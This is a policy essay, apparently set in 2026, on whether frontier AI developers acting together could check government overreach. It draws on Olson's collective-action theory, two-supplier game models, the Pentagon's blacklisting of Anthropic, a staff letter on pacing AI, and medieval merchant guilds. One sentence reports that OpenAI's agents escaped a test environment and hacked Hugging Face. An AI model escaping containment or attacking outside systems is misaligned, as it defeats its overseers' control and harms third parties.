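# Collective Action Among Frontier AI Developers as a Check on Government

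## The companies, the governments and the problem of acting together

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which some 2026 documents call SpaceX. They compete hard for customers, and some of their most important customers are governments. Occasionally they also act together in dealing with a government. In collective action of this kind, several parties work towards a shared end that none of them could achieve alone. It can be a common lobbying position, a shared set of safety standards or an agreement not to sell something.

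In 2026 it became a practical question whether frontier AI developers, acting together, could serve as a check on government, meaning an independent power that can stop state overreach or make it harder. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its contracts after the company refused to permit certain military uses of its model. The heads of rival companies published overlapping plans for regulating their own industry, and three of those companies began planning a joint standards body. Nearly all of this happened in the United States, where the companies are based.

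### Regulator and customer

Governments regulate these companies, and governments also buy from them.

In 2026 the US government regulated frontier AI largely by request. An executive order of 2 June sought up to 30 days for officials to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The government still stepped in twice within five weeks that summer to restrict or delay new models over fears about cyberattacks, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's (The Next Web, *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*).

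As a customer, the government negotiates with AI developers over how it may use their products. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

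The two relations would matter less if they stayed apart. They don't. Officials who lose an argument as customers can reach for their powers as regulators, and a company that hopes for lenient rules has a reason to be an agreeable supplier. A US government has at least these instruments:

- Statute: a legislature imposes duties, such as publishing safety plans or reporting accidents, and courts enforce them.
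- Procurement terms: an agency writes conditions into a contract, such as the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" term, under which the law is the only limit on how it may use a model.
- Supply chain risk designation: an agency shuts a supplier out of its contracts and, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, can forbid its contractors to use the supplier's products.
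- Export controls: the Commerce Department requires a licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals, the kind of power behind an export order of June 2026.
- The Defense Production Act: a law of 1950 under which the president can make companies put defence orders ahead of their other customers.
- Antitrust and consumer-protection enforcement: the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission investigate and sue companies that collude, abuse market power or deceive customers.

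Unlike a statute, which binds every developer it covers, a designation falls on one company. Its rivals may even profit, since another company will probably fill the order.

### Few sellers, and all of them rivals

A buyer with only five possible suppliers of something it badly wants cannot easily ignore a refusal. Seventeen former national security officials made roughly this point in a court filing of October 2026, noting that the Pentagon remained interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities, after excluding the company, MeriTalk reported. The officials were arguing for Anthropic's side of the case and had every reason to stress this, but it is ordinary economics that a seller has more bargaining power when the buyer has fewer substitutes.

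Governments also depend on developers for knowledge. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders think the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, lacks the expertise and money to examine the most complex systems properly. Their view should be discounted somewhat, because the industry was then planning its own testing and standards organisation. Companies also have political influence. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language report that relies on unnamed sources, says the White House drafted an order for a public-private AI regulator, but the draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly objected.

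Competition among developers undoes much of this leverage. If one developer refuses a government's terms, officials can give the contract to a competitor, whose model may be only slightly worse for their purposes. The developers therefore have leverage as a group only while they act together, and each has an ongoing commercial reason not to.

They also want different things from the state. The heads of Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI and Anthropic all called in mid-2026 for independent testing before release and for a single standards body, with the United States in the lead, but they disagreed on how much power Washington should hold. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a release, while Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would start with voluntary reviews by a body that industry pays for and government oversees. Sam Altman of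 OpenAI prefers an international forum. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards altogether, which all five would have to overcome to form a common front.

### Olson's account of why groups fail to act

The standard theory of this problem comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it, even if all of them are rational and would be better off if everyone acted. Many social scientists had previously taken it for granted that such groups would act.

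Olson's argument depends on the idea of a public good, which he defined as a good that, if anyone in a group consumes it, cannot feasibly be withheld from the others in that group. National defence is the usual example. A tariff is also a public good for the industry it protects, because every firm gets the higher price whether or not it paid for the lobbying. Public goods create a temptation to free ride, which means enjoying the good while others bear the cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of air pollution, where each person breathes the cleaner air that other people's restraint produces and so has little reason to pollute less.

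Olson put the condition for action in simple algebra. Let $V_g$ be the value of the good to the whole group, $V_i$ its value to member $i$, and $C$ its cost. Member $i$ receives the fraction $F_i = V_i/V_g$ of the total benefit. That member gains from paying the entire cost alone whenever $V_i > C$, which is the same as

$$F_i > \frac{C}{V_g}.$$

Suppose a favourable court ruling would be worth 100 to an industry of five developers, or 20 to each. If the lawsuit costs 15, any one of them would profit by suing alone, and somebody probably will. If it costs 40, nobody will sue alone, although the five would gain 60 in total by splitting the bill. But if one developer's share of the benefit is 50, it will pay the 40 by itself and the other four will ride free. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought it helped explain why large countries carry so much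 of the cost of their alliances.

Even when someone pays, the group gets too little of the shared good. A member acting alone keeps spending until its own share of the extra benefit equals the extra cost. If five members share the benefit equally, that member stops when another dollar of spending would still bring the group five dollars of benefit.

Olson concluded from this that larger groups find it harder to act together. Each member's share of the benefit is smaller, a small subset of members is less likely to gain enough to do the job themselves, and organising costs more. He borrowed David Hume's example of neighbours who share a meadow. Two neighbours can agree to drain it because each can see that the project will collapse if he drops out, but a thousand neighbours will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

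In Olson's theory, the small number of developers makes joint action possible but doesn't make it likely. He sorted groups into three types. A "privileged" group has at least one member who would gain even if it provided the whole good alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member has a stake that large, but there are few enough members to notice whether each of the others is contributing. A "latent" group is so big that nobody notices, and its members will not act without coercion or a separate reward for taking part. Frontier AI developers are either a privileged or an intermediate group, depending on how much the action demands of them. Olson held that an intermediate group may or may not obtain its collective good, and that it cannot do so without some coordination.

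Olson's evidence for the advantage of small groups was suggestive at best. He cited a study of a large bank in which the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. But people who want decisions set up small committees, so the figures may reflect that choice as much as any effect of size. Later work has questioned his claim that large groups tend to fail. The sociologist Pamela Oliver (2014) pointed out that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* describes laboratory experiments with groups of up to 100 people, some of which provided a public good as well as small groups did, even though each person's contribution made almost no difference.

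Neither objection weakens the theory much as it applies to five companies, because both concern large groups that do better than Olson expected. They matter more for people whose interests may oppose the companies'. In a later encyclopedia entry, *collective action*, Olson (2008) argued that consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed rarely organise while concentrated industries often do, and that collective action therefore tends to favour those who are already well placed. If large groups can organise more readily than he thought, that advantage is smaller.

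### Why a limit on the state is a public good for the industry

If a court held that the Pentagon may not blacklist a supplier over the conditions the supplier puts on its product, every developer could negotiate with less fear, including the ones that kept quiet. Nobody could feasibly deny them this benefit, so it closely fits Olson's definition of a collective good. Whoever fought the case would bear the cost.

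The effect also works in reverse. When Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October 2026, it argued that its defeat in a federal appeals court leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The seventeen former officials likewise warned that the ruling could affect how other AI developers bargain with the government. These are advocates' claims, but a precedent applies to the whole industry whichever way the case is decided.

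Anthropic's decision to sue also fits the algebra of collective action, in which a group member with a large enough stake will act without waiting for the others. The designation affected Anthropic directly, so its stake in the outcome was far larger than any rival's.

Olson distinguished "inclusive" goods from "exclusive" ones. More people can share an inclusive good, such as lower taxes for an industry, without leaving less for the rest, so the group welcomes new members. With an exclusive good, such as sales in a market, what one member takes another loses. Olson stressed that the same firms can be an inclusive group when they lobby and an exclusive one when they sell. For AI developers, a limit on government conduct is an inclusive good and a government contract is an exclusive one. When an agency penalises one developer, the others therefore have an interest in that developer winning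 the argument, but also in it losing the business.

Olson's reasoning about market collusion bears directly on any agreement to refuse a sale. He argued that collusion usually needs nearly everyone, since a single holdout can take the business the others have given up, and that this gives the holdout extraordinary bargaining power. He allowed an exception for holdouts whose costs rise steeply as they expand. That exception probably matters little here, because a developer that has already trained a model can supply one more agency for a small fraction of the training cost.

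Spending on safety has much the same structure. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, treats the capacity to withstand AI failures as a public good whose benefits spread across society while the costs fall on those who slow their development or narrow their deployment. He expects free riding and holdouts unless companies see the rules as fair and equally binding on their competitors. He also notes that developers gain from staying vague because it preserves their bargaining power with regulators and with one another.

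A public good for an industry can still be bad for everyone else. Olson noted in a footnote that a tariff is a public good to the industry that sought it, and that its removal would be a public good to the customers. A limit on government conduct could stop a government from using AI for mass domestic surveillance, or from testing a dangerous model before release. Developers might organise for either limit, and the theory of collective action gives no reason to expect the first over the second.

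Can companies that compete this closely act together in dealing with a government? If they can, does that restrain the state or only win them better terms? And who benefits, the public or the companies already in the lead?

### The main events of 2026

- 3 March: Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk, by MeriTalk's dating.
- 2 June: the White House issues the order on 30-day assessments that Cameron described.
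- 28 August: Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports a California judge's finding of unlawful retaliation.
- 12 September: Amodei publishes an essay calling on the industry to slow down, which ETV Bharat covered.
- 15 September: OpenAI says that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
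- 25 September: the federal appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel designation under a different statute, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.
- 29 September: the White House unveils an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry, the subject of Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.
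- 3 December: officials meet the accord's six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) and set deadlines, the first on 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

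## Forms of joint action and why rivals find it hard

Forms of joint action among frontier AI developers differ in how much they limit each company's freedom to change its mind later. From loosest to tightest, the main forms are parallel conduct, joint statements, information sharing, common standards, joint limits on development and joint refusal to supply. This order is rough, since a vague standard may bind a company less than a firm promise to report accidents.

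### From parallel conduct to joint refusal

Companies engage in parallel conduct when they do the same thing without having agreed to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* likened this to recent delays at OpenAI, but the two companies had different reasons for slowing down. Altman said in July that OpenAI had paused training because its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

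If Anthropic had told OpenAI that it would wait six weeks provided OpenAI waited too, the same delays would have amounted to an agreement. They would have looked the same to outsiders, but competition law treats agreements between rivals much more harshly than similar decisions made independently. By November lawyers were advising developers on the problem, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Parallel conduct avoids most of the antitrust risk, but it lasts only as long as each company wants it to.

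A joint statement doesn't require its signatories to do anything afterwards, and companies can sign statements with conflicting aims. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed a letter in favour of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that, within days, staff at some of the same firms were asking for a way to slow AI down.

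Sharing information is harder, because a company cannot take back what its rivals have learned. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal figures on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). His *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model at about 0.76 had begun producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that no comparable measurements from other laboratories were available, so rivals could benefit from OpenAI's disclosure without making their own. In a standing exchange, of the kind the industry's Frontier Model Forum exists to arrange, each member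 is expected to disclose because the others do.

With common standards, companies accept duties about how they work. The six signatories of the White House accord agreed in December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of that month, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies share these deadlines, but each builds its own controls. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create could bring them closer to a single set of rules.

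Joint limits on development go further, since they restrict the product itself. In the same essay, Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to pass a certain level of perplexity, combined with other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He expected new and unpredictable capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He acknowledged that companies train and test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that perplexity misses gains that come after pretraining, such as those from teaching a model to reason step by step. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system. Rivals might well agree that a limit is desirable but fail to find a measure that they can all check and that is hard to get around.

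A joint refusal to supply is an agreement not to sell, or not to sell on certain terms. For example, developers might agree not to provide models for mass domestic surveillance. Of the six forms, this one puts the most direct pressure on a government as a customer. It is also the hardest to sustain because, as Olson pointed out about collusion, one firm that stays out can take the business that the others give up. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it did so without any such agreement.

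### Companies and their employees

Employees can act together even when their employers do not. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argued that researchers and engineers at AI companies are political actors in their own right, with bargaining power because their skills are scarce and in high demand. Her clearest example is from 2018, when Google's employees pressed the company to back out of Project Maven, a Defense Department AI programme. Their pressure changed what one supplier was willing to sell, and it required no agreement among suppliers.

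Employees can also cooperate across companies more easily. A researcher at OpenAI and another at Google can sign the same letter without either firm giving up a customer, as staff did in letters about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But they cannot commit their employers to anything, and can only make a decision more damaging to the company by embarrassing it or leaving. It is uncertain how often they will do so, and Reis herself cited signs that AI companies now take on more military work with less resistance from their workers.

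The distinction between personal and company action is less clear when senior executives sign staff letters. Readers will reasonably take a chief executive's signature as a hint about company policy, even if everyone formally signs as an individual.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

These distinctions matter for *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that each company and each country faces strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200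 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

The Next Web counted 1,134 signers on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave a figure of 1,324. They were spread unevenly. In an early tally that Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduced, Andrew Trask searched the list of names and compared the results with headcounts from LinkedIn:

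| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic had about a fifth of the employees in the table and half of the signatures, a gap too large to be explained by the imprecision of LinkedIn headcounts. Staff at Meta, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and the start-up Thinking Machines also signed, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. Mowshowitz considered xAI the one conspicuous absence.

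The signers were much more senior than the percentages suggest. They included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. OpenAI's endorsement was hedged. It said only that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta best illustrates why staff and company need separate treatment. On the day its chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according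 to The Next Web. Staff and company are harder to separate at OpenAI, because Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The letter is a petition to the US government, and its signers promised one another nothing. They set out no threshold at which anyone would slow down, no way to check compliance and no penalty. Even if a company's entire staff had signed, the company could have started its largest training run the next day without breaking a promise.

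The signers also disagreed, as comments collected by The Decoder show. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government stepped in. People who differ this much could not have negotiated a joint limit in a week, but they could sign a petition because it left these questions open. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, gave much of the credit to its drafting, which separated preparing to slow down from slowing down and did not spell out the worst dangers.

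Schulman wrote that he signed the letter because it helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Many researchers at rival companies may already have privately favoured a way to slow down, but after the letter each of them knew that the others did, and knew that the others knew it too. Whether this changes anyone's behaviour depends on what each company stands to gain by going ahead while the others hold back.

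Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought that the signers did not need Washington at all. "It is their company. They could just stop", he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web. He has a point, since Anthropic did delay its next model four months later without waiting for anybody. But a company that stops alone loses ground to one that doesn't, which limits how far it can go. Anthropic's own proposals give a rough idea of that limit. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's plans, that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of everyone. Calling for a long legal wait is easier than observing one, so the comparison probably overstates how much Anthropic would accept. Still, a company that expected its rivals to follow its example would have less need of a law.

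### A game between two suppliers

A simple game shows why a company might abandon a joint refusal it wants to succeed. Two suppliers sell AI models to a government, and both contracts contain a limit, such as a ban on mass domestic surveillance. The government demands that they drop it. Each supplier accepts or refuses without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented for illustration.

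- If both accept, they share the business on the government's terms and get 2 each.
- If one accepts alone, it takes all the business and gets 7. The refuser loses its contract, suffers a government sanction and gets −8.
- If both refuse, the government gives way with probability 0.6. The suppliers then keep both their contracts and the limit, which is worth 5 to each. With probability 0.4 the government holds firm and each supplier loses 2.

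The expected payoff from refusing together is therefore

$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times (-2) = 2.2.$$

In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to supplier A and the second is the payoff to supplier B.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 2.2, 2.2 | −8, 7 |
| **A accepts** | 7, −8 | 2, 2 |

If B accepts, A gets 2 by accepting and −8 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 7 by accepting and 2.2 by refusing. Accepting is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy. B is in the same position. Both therefore accept and get 2 each, although each would have got 2.2 if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

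A promise to refuse does not help here. If B makes one and A believes it, A gains 4.8 by accepting, which is more than it would gain if it doubted B.

The result also depends on how likely a joint refusal is to work. If $q$ is the probability that the government gives way, refusing together is worth $5q - 2(1-q)$ to each supplier, which exceeds 2 only when $q$ is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. Below that, the two suppliers would prefer to accept even if they could sign a binding contract to refuse. So a government that can convince suppliers it will hold firm does not need to divide them.

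### Changing the payoffs

Suppose a supplier that accepts alone damages its reputation and loses customers or engineers. Once that loss exceeds 4.8, accepting alone brings less than the 2.2 from refusing together. Each supplier then prefers to refuse if the other refuses and to accept if the other accepts. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one can catch a hare alone. Both refusing and both accepting are equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither supplier would gain by switching on its own.

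Which one occurs depends on how sure each supplier is that the other will refuse. With a reputational cost of 4.9, a supplier should refuse only if it is about 99 percent sure that the other will too, because refusing alone would hurt it so much. With a cost of 6, it needs to be about 89 percent sure. A public letter gives no one a reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt it can make suppliers more confident in each other. It may also raise the reputational cost of giving in.

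Protecting refusers from retaliation would not by itself make refusal worthwhile. Suppose a court forbids the sanction, so that a lone refuser gets 0 instead of −8. Accepting still has the higher payoff whether the rival accepts (2 against 0) or refuses (7 against 2.2). A supplier that refuses alone loses the business, and no court will order its rival to turn that business down. A ruling against retaliation helps when companies already have another reason to refuse. If the reputational cost is 6 and there is no sanction, a supplier needs to be only about 63 percent sure that its rival will refuse before refusing makes sense.

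If a law sets the limit for every supplier, neither company can win business by dropping the limit, and the government cannot demand that they do. Each company then gets 5, which is 3 more than when both give in, so each has a reason to lobby for the law, although each would prefer to be the only supplier exempt from it. Passing the law is politically difficult because suppliers can only ask for it, and the state has to bind itself. In the American case, Congress would have to limit what the Pentagon may buy or do.

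The race to build more capable models, which Axios called "the classic prisoner's dilemma", need not have the same structure, because a company that races alone might cause a disaster that harms the company too. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1 to a developer, losing it −1 and a catastrophe −4, and that both get 0 if they slow down together. If the winner's model causes a catastrophe with probability $d$, a developer that races alone expects $(1-d) - 4d = 1 - 5d$. When $d$ is below 20 percent, racing alone beats slowing down together, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 20 percent it is a stag hunt, and a developer that trusted its rival to slow down would want to slow down too. So companies that disagree about the danger may also disagree about which game they are in.

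In a stag hunt over pacing, developers mainly need assurance that the others have slowed down. Nolan reported that the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. This puts them in an odd position, because they want the state's help in binding one another while they bargain with it as their customer.

### What the two-supplier game leaves out

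Real suppliers deal with the government, and with each other, more than once. Suppose each refuses for as long as the other has always refused, and accepts for good after the first betrayal. Refusing brings 2.2 in every round. Breaking ranks brings 7 once and 2 in every round after that. If a supplier gives the next round a weight of $\delta$ relative to the present one, refusing pays when

$$\frac{2.2}{1-\delta} \geq 7 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta},$$

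which means that $\delta$ must be at least 0.96. Few companies care that much about next year's contract, particularly in an industry where this year's revenue pays for the next model. The threshold is so high because refusing together is barely better than accepting together. If the government gave way nine times in ten, joint refusal would be worth 4.3 a round and a weight of 0.54 would be enough. Repetition therefore helps suppliers most when they already expect to win.

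There are also five main developers rather than two. If each independently refused with probability 0.9, all five would refuse only 59 percent of the time, and the government may need only one to accept. The chance that all five refuse is higher if the companies watch each other closely, since one refusal can encourage the others. But it may be lower because the last company left to decide has a larger reward for accepting with every rival that refuses.

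The five companies are also unequal. One that earns little from government can afford to refuse, while one whose model is slightly behind may see a rival's refusal as its best chance of winning a contract. A joint refusal is therefore likely to break first at the company that gains most from the others' absence, and the government can seek out that company with an offer. But unequal models can also help the refusers, because if the best developer refuses and the substitutes are much worse, the government may have to bargain with it even though another company has accepted.

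The game treats customers and staff only as a fixed reputational penalty. In practice, they may reward or punish a company for either accepting or refusing. A business customer may admire a supplier for standing up to the government but still leave, because a sanctioned supplier puts the customer's own government contracts at risk. Employees may disagree about military work. Google would have had much less reason to give up Project Maven if its staff had not objected, and staff at competing suppliers may not all object at the same time.

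## What counts as a check on government

Suppose all five developers did manage to refuse a government's terms together. They might be holding out for a higher price, or for a promise that nobody will inspect their models, and neither motive would make them a check on government. A company or a group of companies acts as a check only if it meets four conditions:

- Independence: the government cannot decide what the company does by threatening its income, its legal standing or its managers.
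- Power: the company can withhold something the government needs, or can make the government's plans slower, more expensive or more embarrassing.
- Overreach: the company uses its power against conduct that exceeds the government's legal authority, or that turns a lawful power to a purpose the legislature never intended. It does not use it against ordinary regulation, such as a duty to report accidents.
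- Answerability: somebody else, usually a court or a legislature, can overrule the company, and can find out enough about its conduct to know when to do so.

Independence is a matter of degree. American federal judges are paid by the government they restrain, but it cannot cut their pay for an unwelcome ruling. A developer's independence likewise depends on what the government can take away from it, and how easily.

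Overreach is the hardest of the four to judge. According to the University of Oxford's *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026), existing law leaves significant gaps in the governance of AI-enabled domestic surveillance. An agency that works inside such a gap breaks no law, so a company that refuses to help is defending a limit that no legislature has set. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein objected to this arrangement in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (February 2026). He thought the threat to designate Anthropic extreme, but saw a deeper problem in rules that come out of "ad hoc haggling". Critics also object to these refusals on democratic grounds. A refusal inside a legal gap can still meet the overreach condition if the company is leaving the question for a legislature to decide and will accept its decision.

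### Lobbying, capture and the private veto

Lobbyists ask officials for a decision, and officials can turn them down. The staff letter of July 2026 was lobbying, and so is political spending against AI laws, which also usually targets ordinary regulation. Lobbying can contribute to a check by persuading a legislature to act, but it doesn't give lobbyists the power to refuse.

Regulatory capture occurs when officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. A company that has captured its regulator has plenty of power over the state, and uses it to get lenient treatment. A company can also rely so heavily on government contracts that it behaves like a branch of the agency that pays it.

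A private veto comes closest to being a check and is the easiest to mistake for one. Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*, a newsletter post, describes the Pentagon's dealings with Elon Musk over Starlink, the satellite internet service that his company SpaceX supplied to Ukraine during the war. Colin Kahl, then a senior Pentagon official, wanted a contract so that Musk could not suddenly decide to stop the service. On the phone, Kahl was deferential and pleaded for a few weeks to draw one up. Musk was independent and powerful, but Washington was not overreaching by wanting the service to continue, and nobody could overrule him until a contract existed.

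The post traces such vetoes to a long process of governments contracting out work they once did themselves. Each contract makes the state more dependent on its suppliers, even if they never use the power this gives them. A government that privatises widely while trying to concentrate authority at the top will therefore keep encountering companies it cannot easily command.

### Why a ruler cheats merchants one at a time

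A medieval government could promise merchants fair treatment and then break its word. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, used a model of repeated dealings to explain how merchant guilds, the organisations of traders from a town or region, solved this problem. The account below follows Avner Greif's later, longer version of the argument in a draft book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*.

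To attract trade, a ruler promises foreign merchants that their goods will be safe. Once the merchants arrive, he can seize the goods or save money by not protecting them. Greif and his co-authors showed that when trade is flourishing, a ruler will not be deterred by the loss of future taxes from a cheated merchant who never comes back.

Let $f(x)$ be the yearly value of trade when $x$ merchants visit a city. It rises with $x$ up to a maximum at $x^*$, where one more merchant adds nothing. The city takes a tax $\tau$ on each pound of trade and spends $c$ on protecting it. Let $\gamma$ be the value today of receiving one pound in every future year. If the city leaves a small share $\varepsilon$ of the merchants unprotected, and only those merchants stay away afterwards, the city's total payoff is at least

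$$f(x^*)\bigl(\tau - c(1-\varepsilon)\bigr) + \gamma(\tau - c)\,f\bigl(x^*(1-\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

Starting from honest treatment, the gain from cheating slightly more is

$$c f(x^*) - \gamma(\tau - c)\,x^* f'(x^*) = c f(x^*) > 0,$$

since $f'(x^*) = 0$ at the maximum. The city always gains by cheating a few.

For example, suppose that annual trade with $x$ merchants is $f(x) = 200x - x^2/10$ pounds, which peaks at £100,000 with 1,000 merchants. The tax is 10 percent of trade, protection costs 5 percent, and the city values all its future income at four times one year's income. Leaving one merchant unprotected saves the city £5. Without him, trade falls by only ten pence a year, which costs the city two pence in total.

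Cheating can profit a city even if other merchants hear of it. If ten merchants leave in sympathy, the city loses £2 but is still better off for having cheated. The model gives the same result whenever the number of merchants who hear of an abuse is proportional to the number who suffer it.

Now suppose that a guild hears of abuses and can announce an embargo that every merchant observes. The city would lose its whole net income of £5,000 a year, worth £20,000 to it today. Even if the guild noticed only one such abuse in a thousand, the expected loss would be £20, four times what the city saves. In general, honest trade can last if

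$$c \leq \gamma(\tau - c).$$

The city now has to weigh the income from an average merchant instead of the income from the last one to arrive.

### Embargo-breakers and the guild's power to punish

Announcing an embargo is not enough, because the city will welcome merchants who ignore it. Greif considered it implausible that a city desperate for trade would keep cheating the few merchants who still came. With most merchants gone, each one who remains is worth more to the city, so it has good reason to treat him well and he has good reason to trust it. In the numerical example, as many as 857 merchants could trade safely during the embargo, so trade would fall by only about 2 percent, too little to deter the city.

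A ruler can divide his suppliers for the same reason. Abusing some makes his promises to the others more believable, because he then needs them more.

A guild therefore needs to punish members who break the embargo. In 1284, after Norwegians pillaged a German ship, German towns banned exports of grain and other food to Norway and posted ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers. Merchants from Bremen refused to cooperate, and the other towns shut them out of all the German trading offices abroad. Many guilds also had valuable privileges at home, such as a monopoly on retail trade in their own town. Members who broke an embargo could lose these privileges, which gave them another reason to comply.

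Foreign merchants moved their trade from Bruges to another town in 1280, and Bruges gave in. Afterwards it respected the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but kept abusing the Germans, whose local office could not bind merchants back home. In 1358 the Hansa, a league that German towns had formed by then, imposed a new embargo and threatened to permanently exclude any member that disobeyed. Bruges offered trading privileges to Cologne, a member, but Cologne refused them. Bruges came to terms in 1360.

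These episodes fit the model well, but they are a handful of cases that Greif interpreted using the model, and other economists read the history differently. Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argued that a guild able to restrict its membership did not need to punish embargo-breakers. *Social Capital and Collusion* points out that much of the favourable modern opinion of merchant guilds rests on this one model. Greif conceded that guilds changed. Once the Hansa had secured its members' rights, it crushed rival groups of traders regardless of which was more efficient. It still had independence and power, but it no longer used them against overreach by rulers.

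### Which of the guild's conditions AI developers meet

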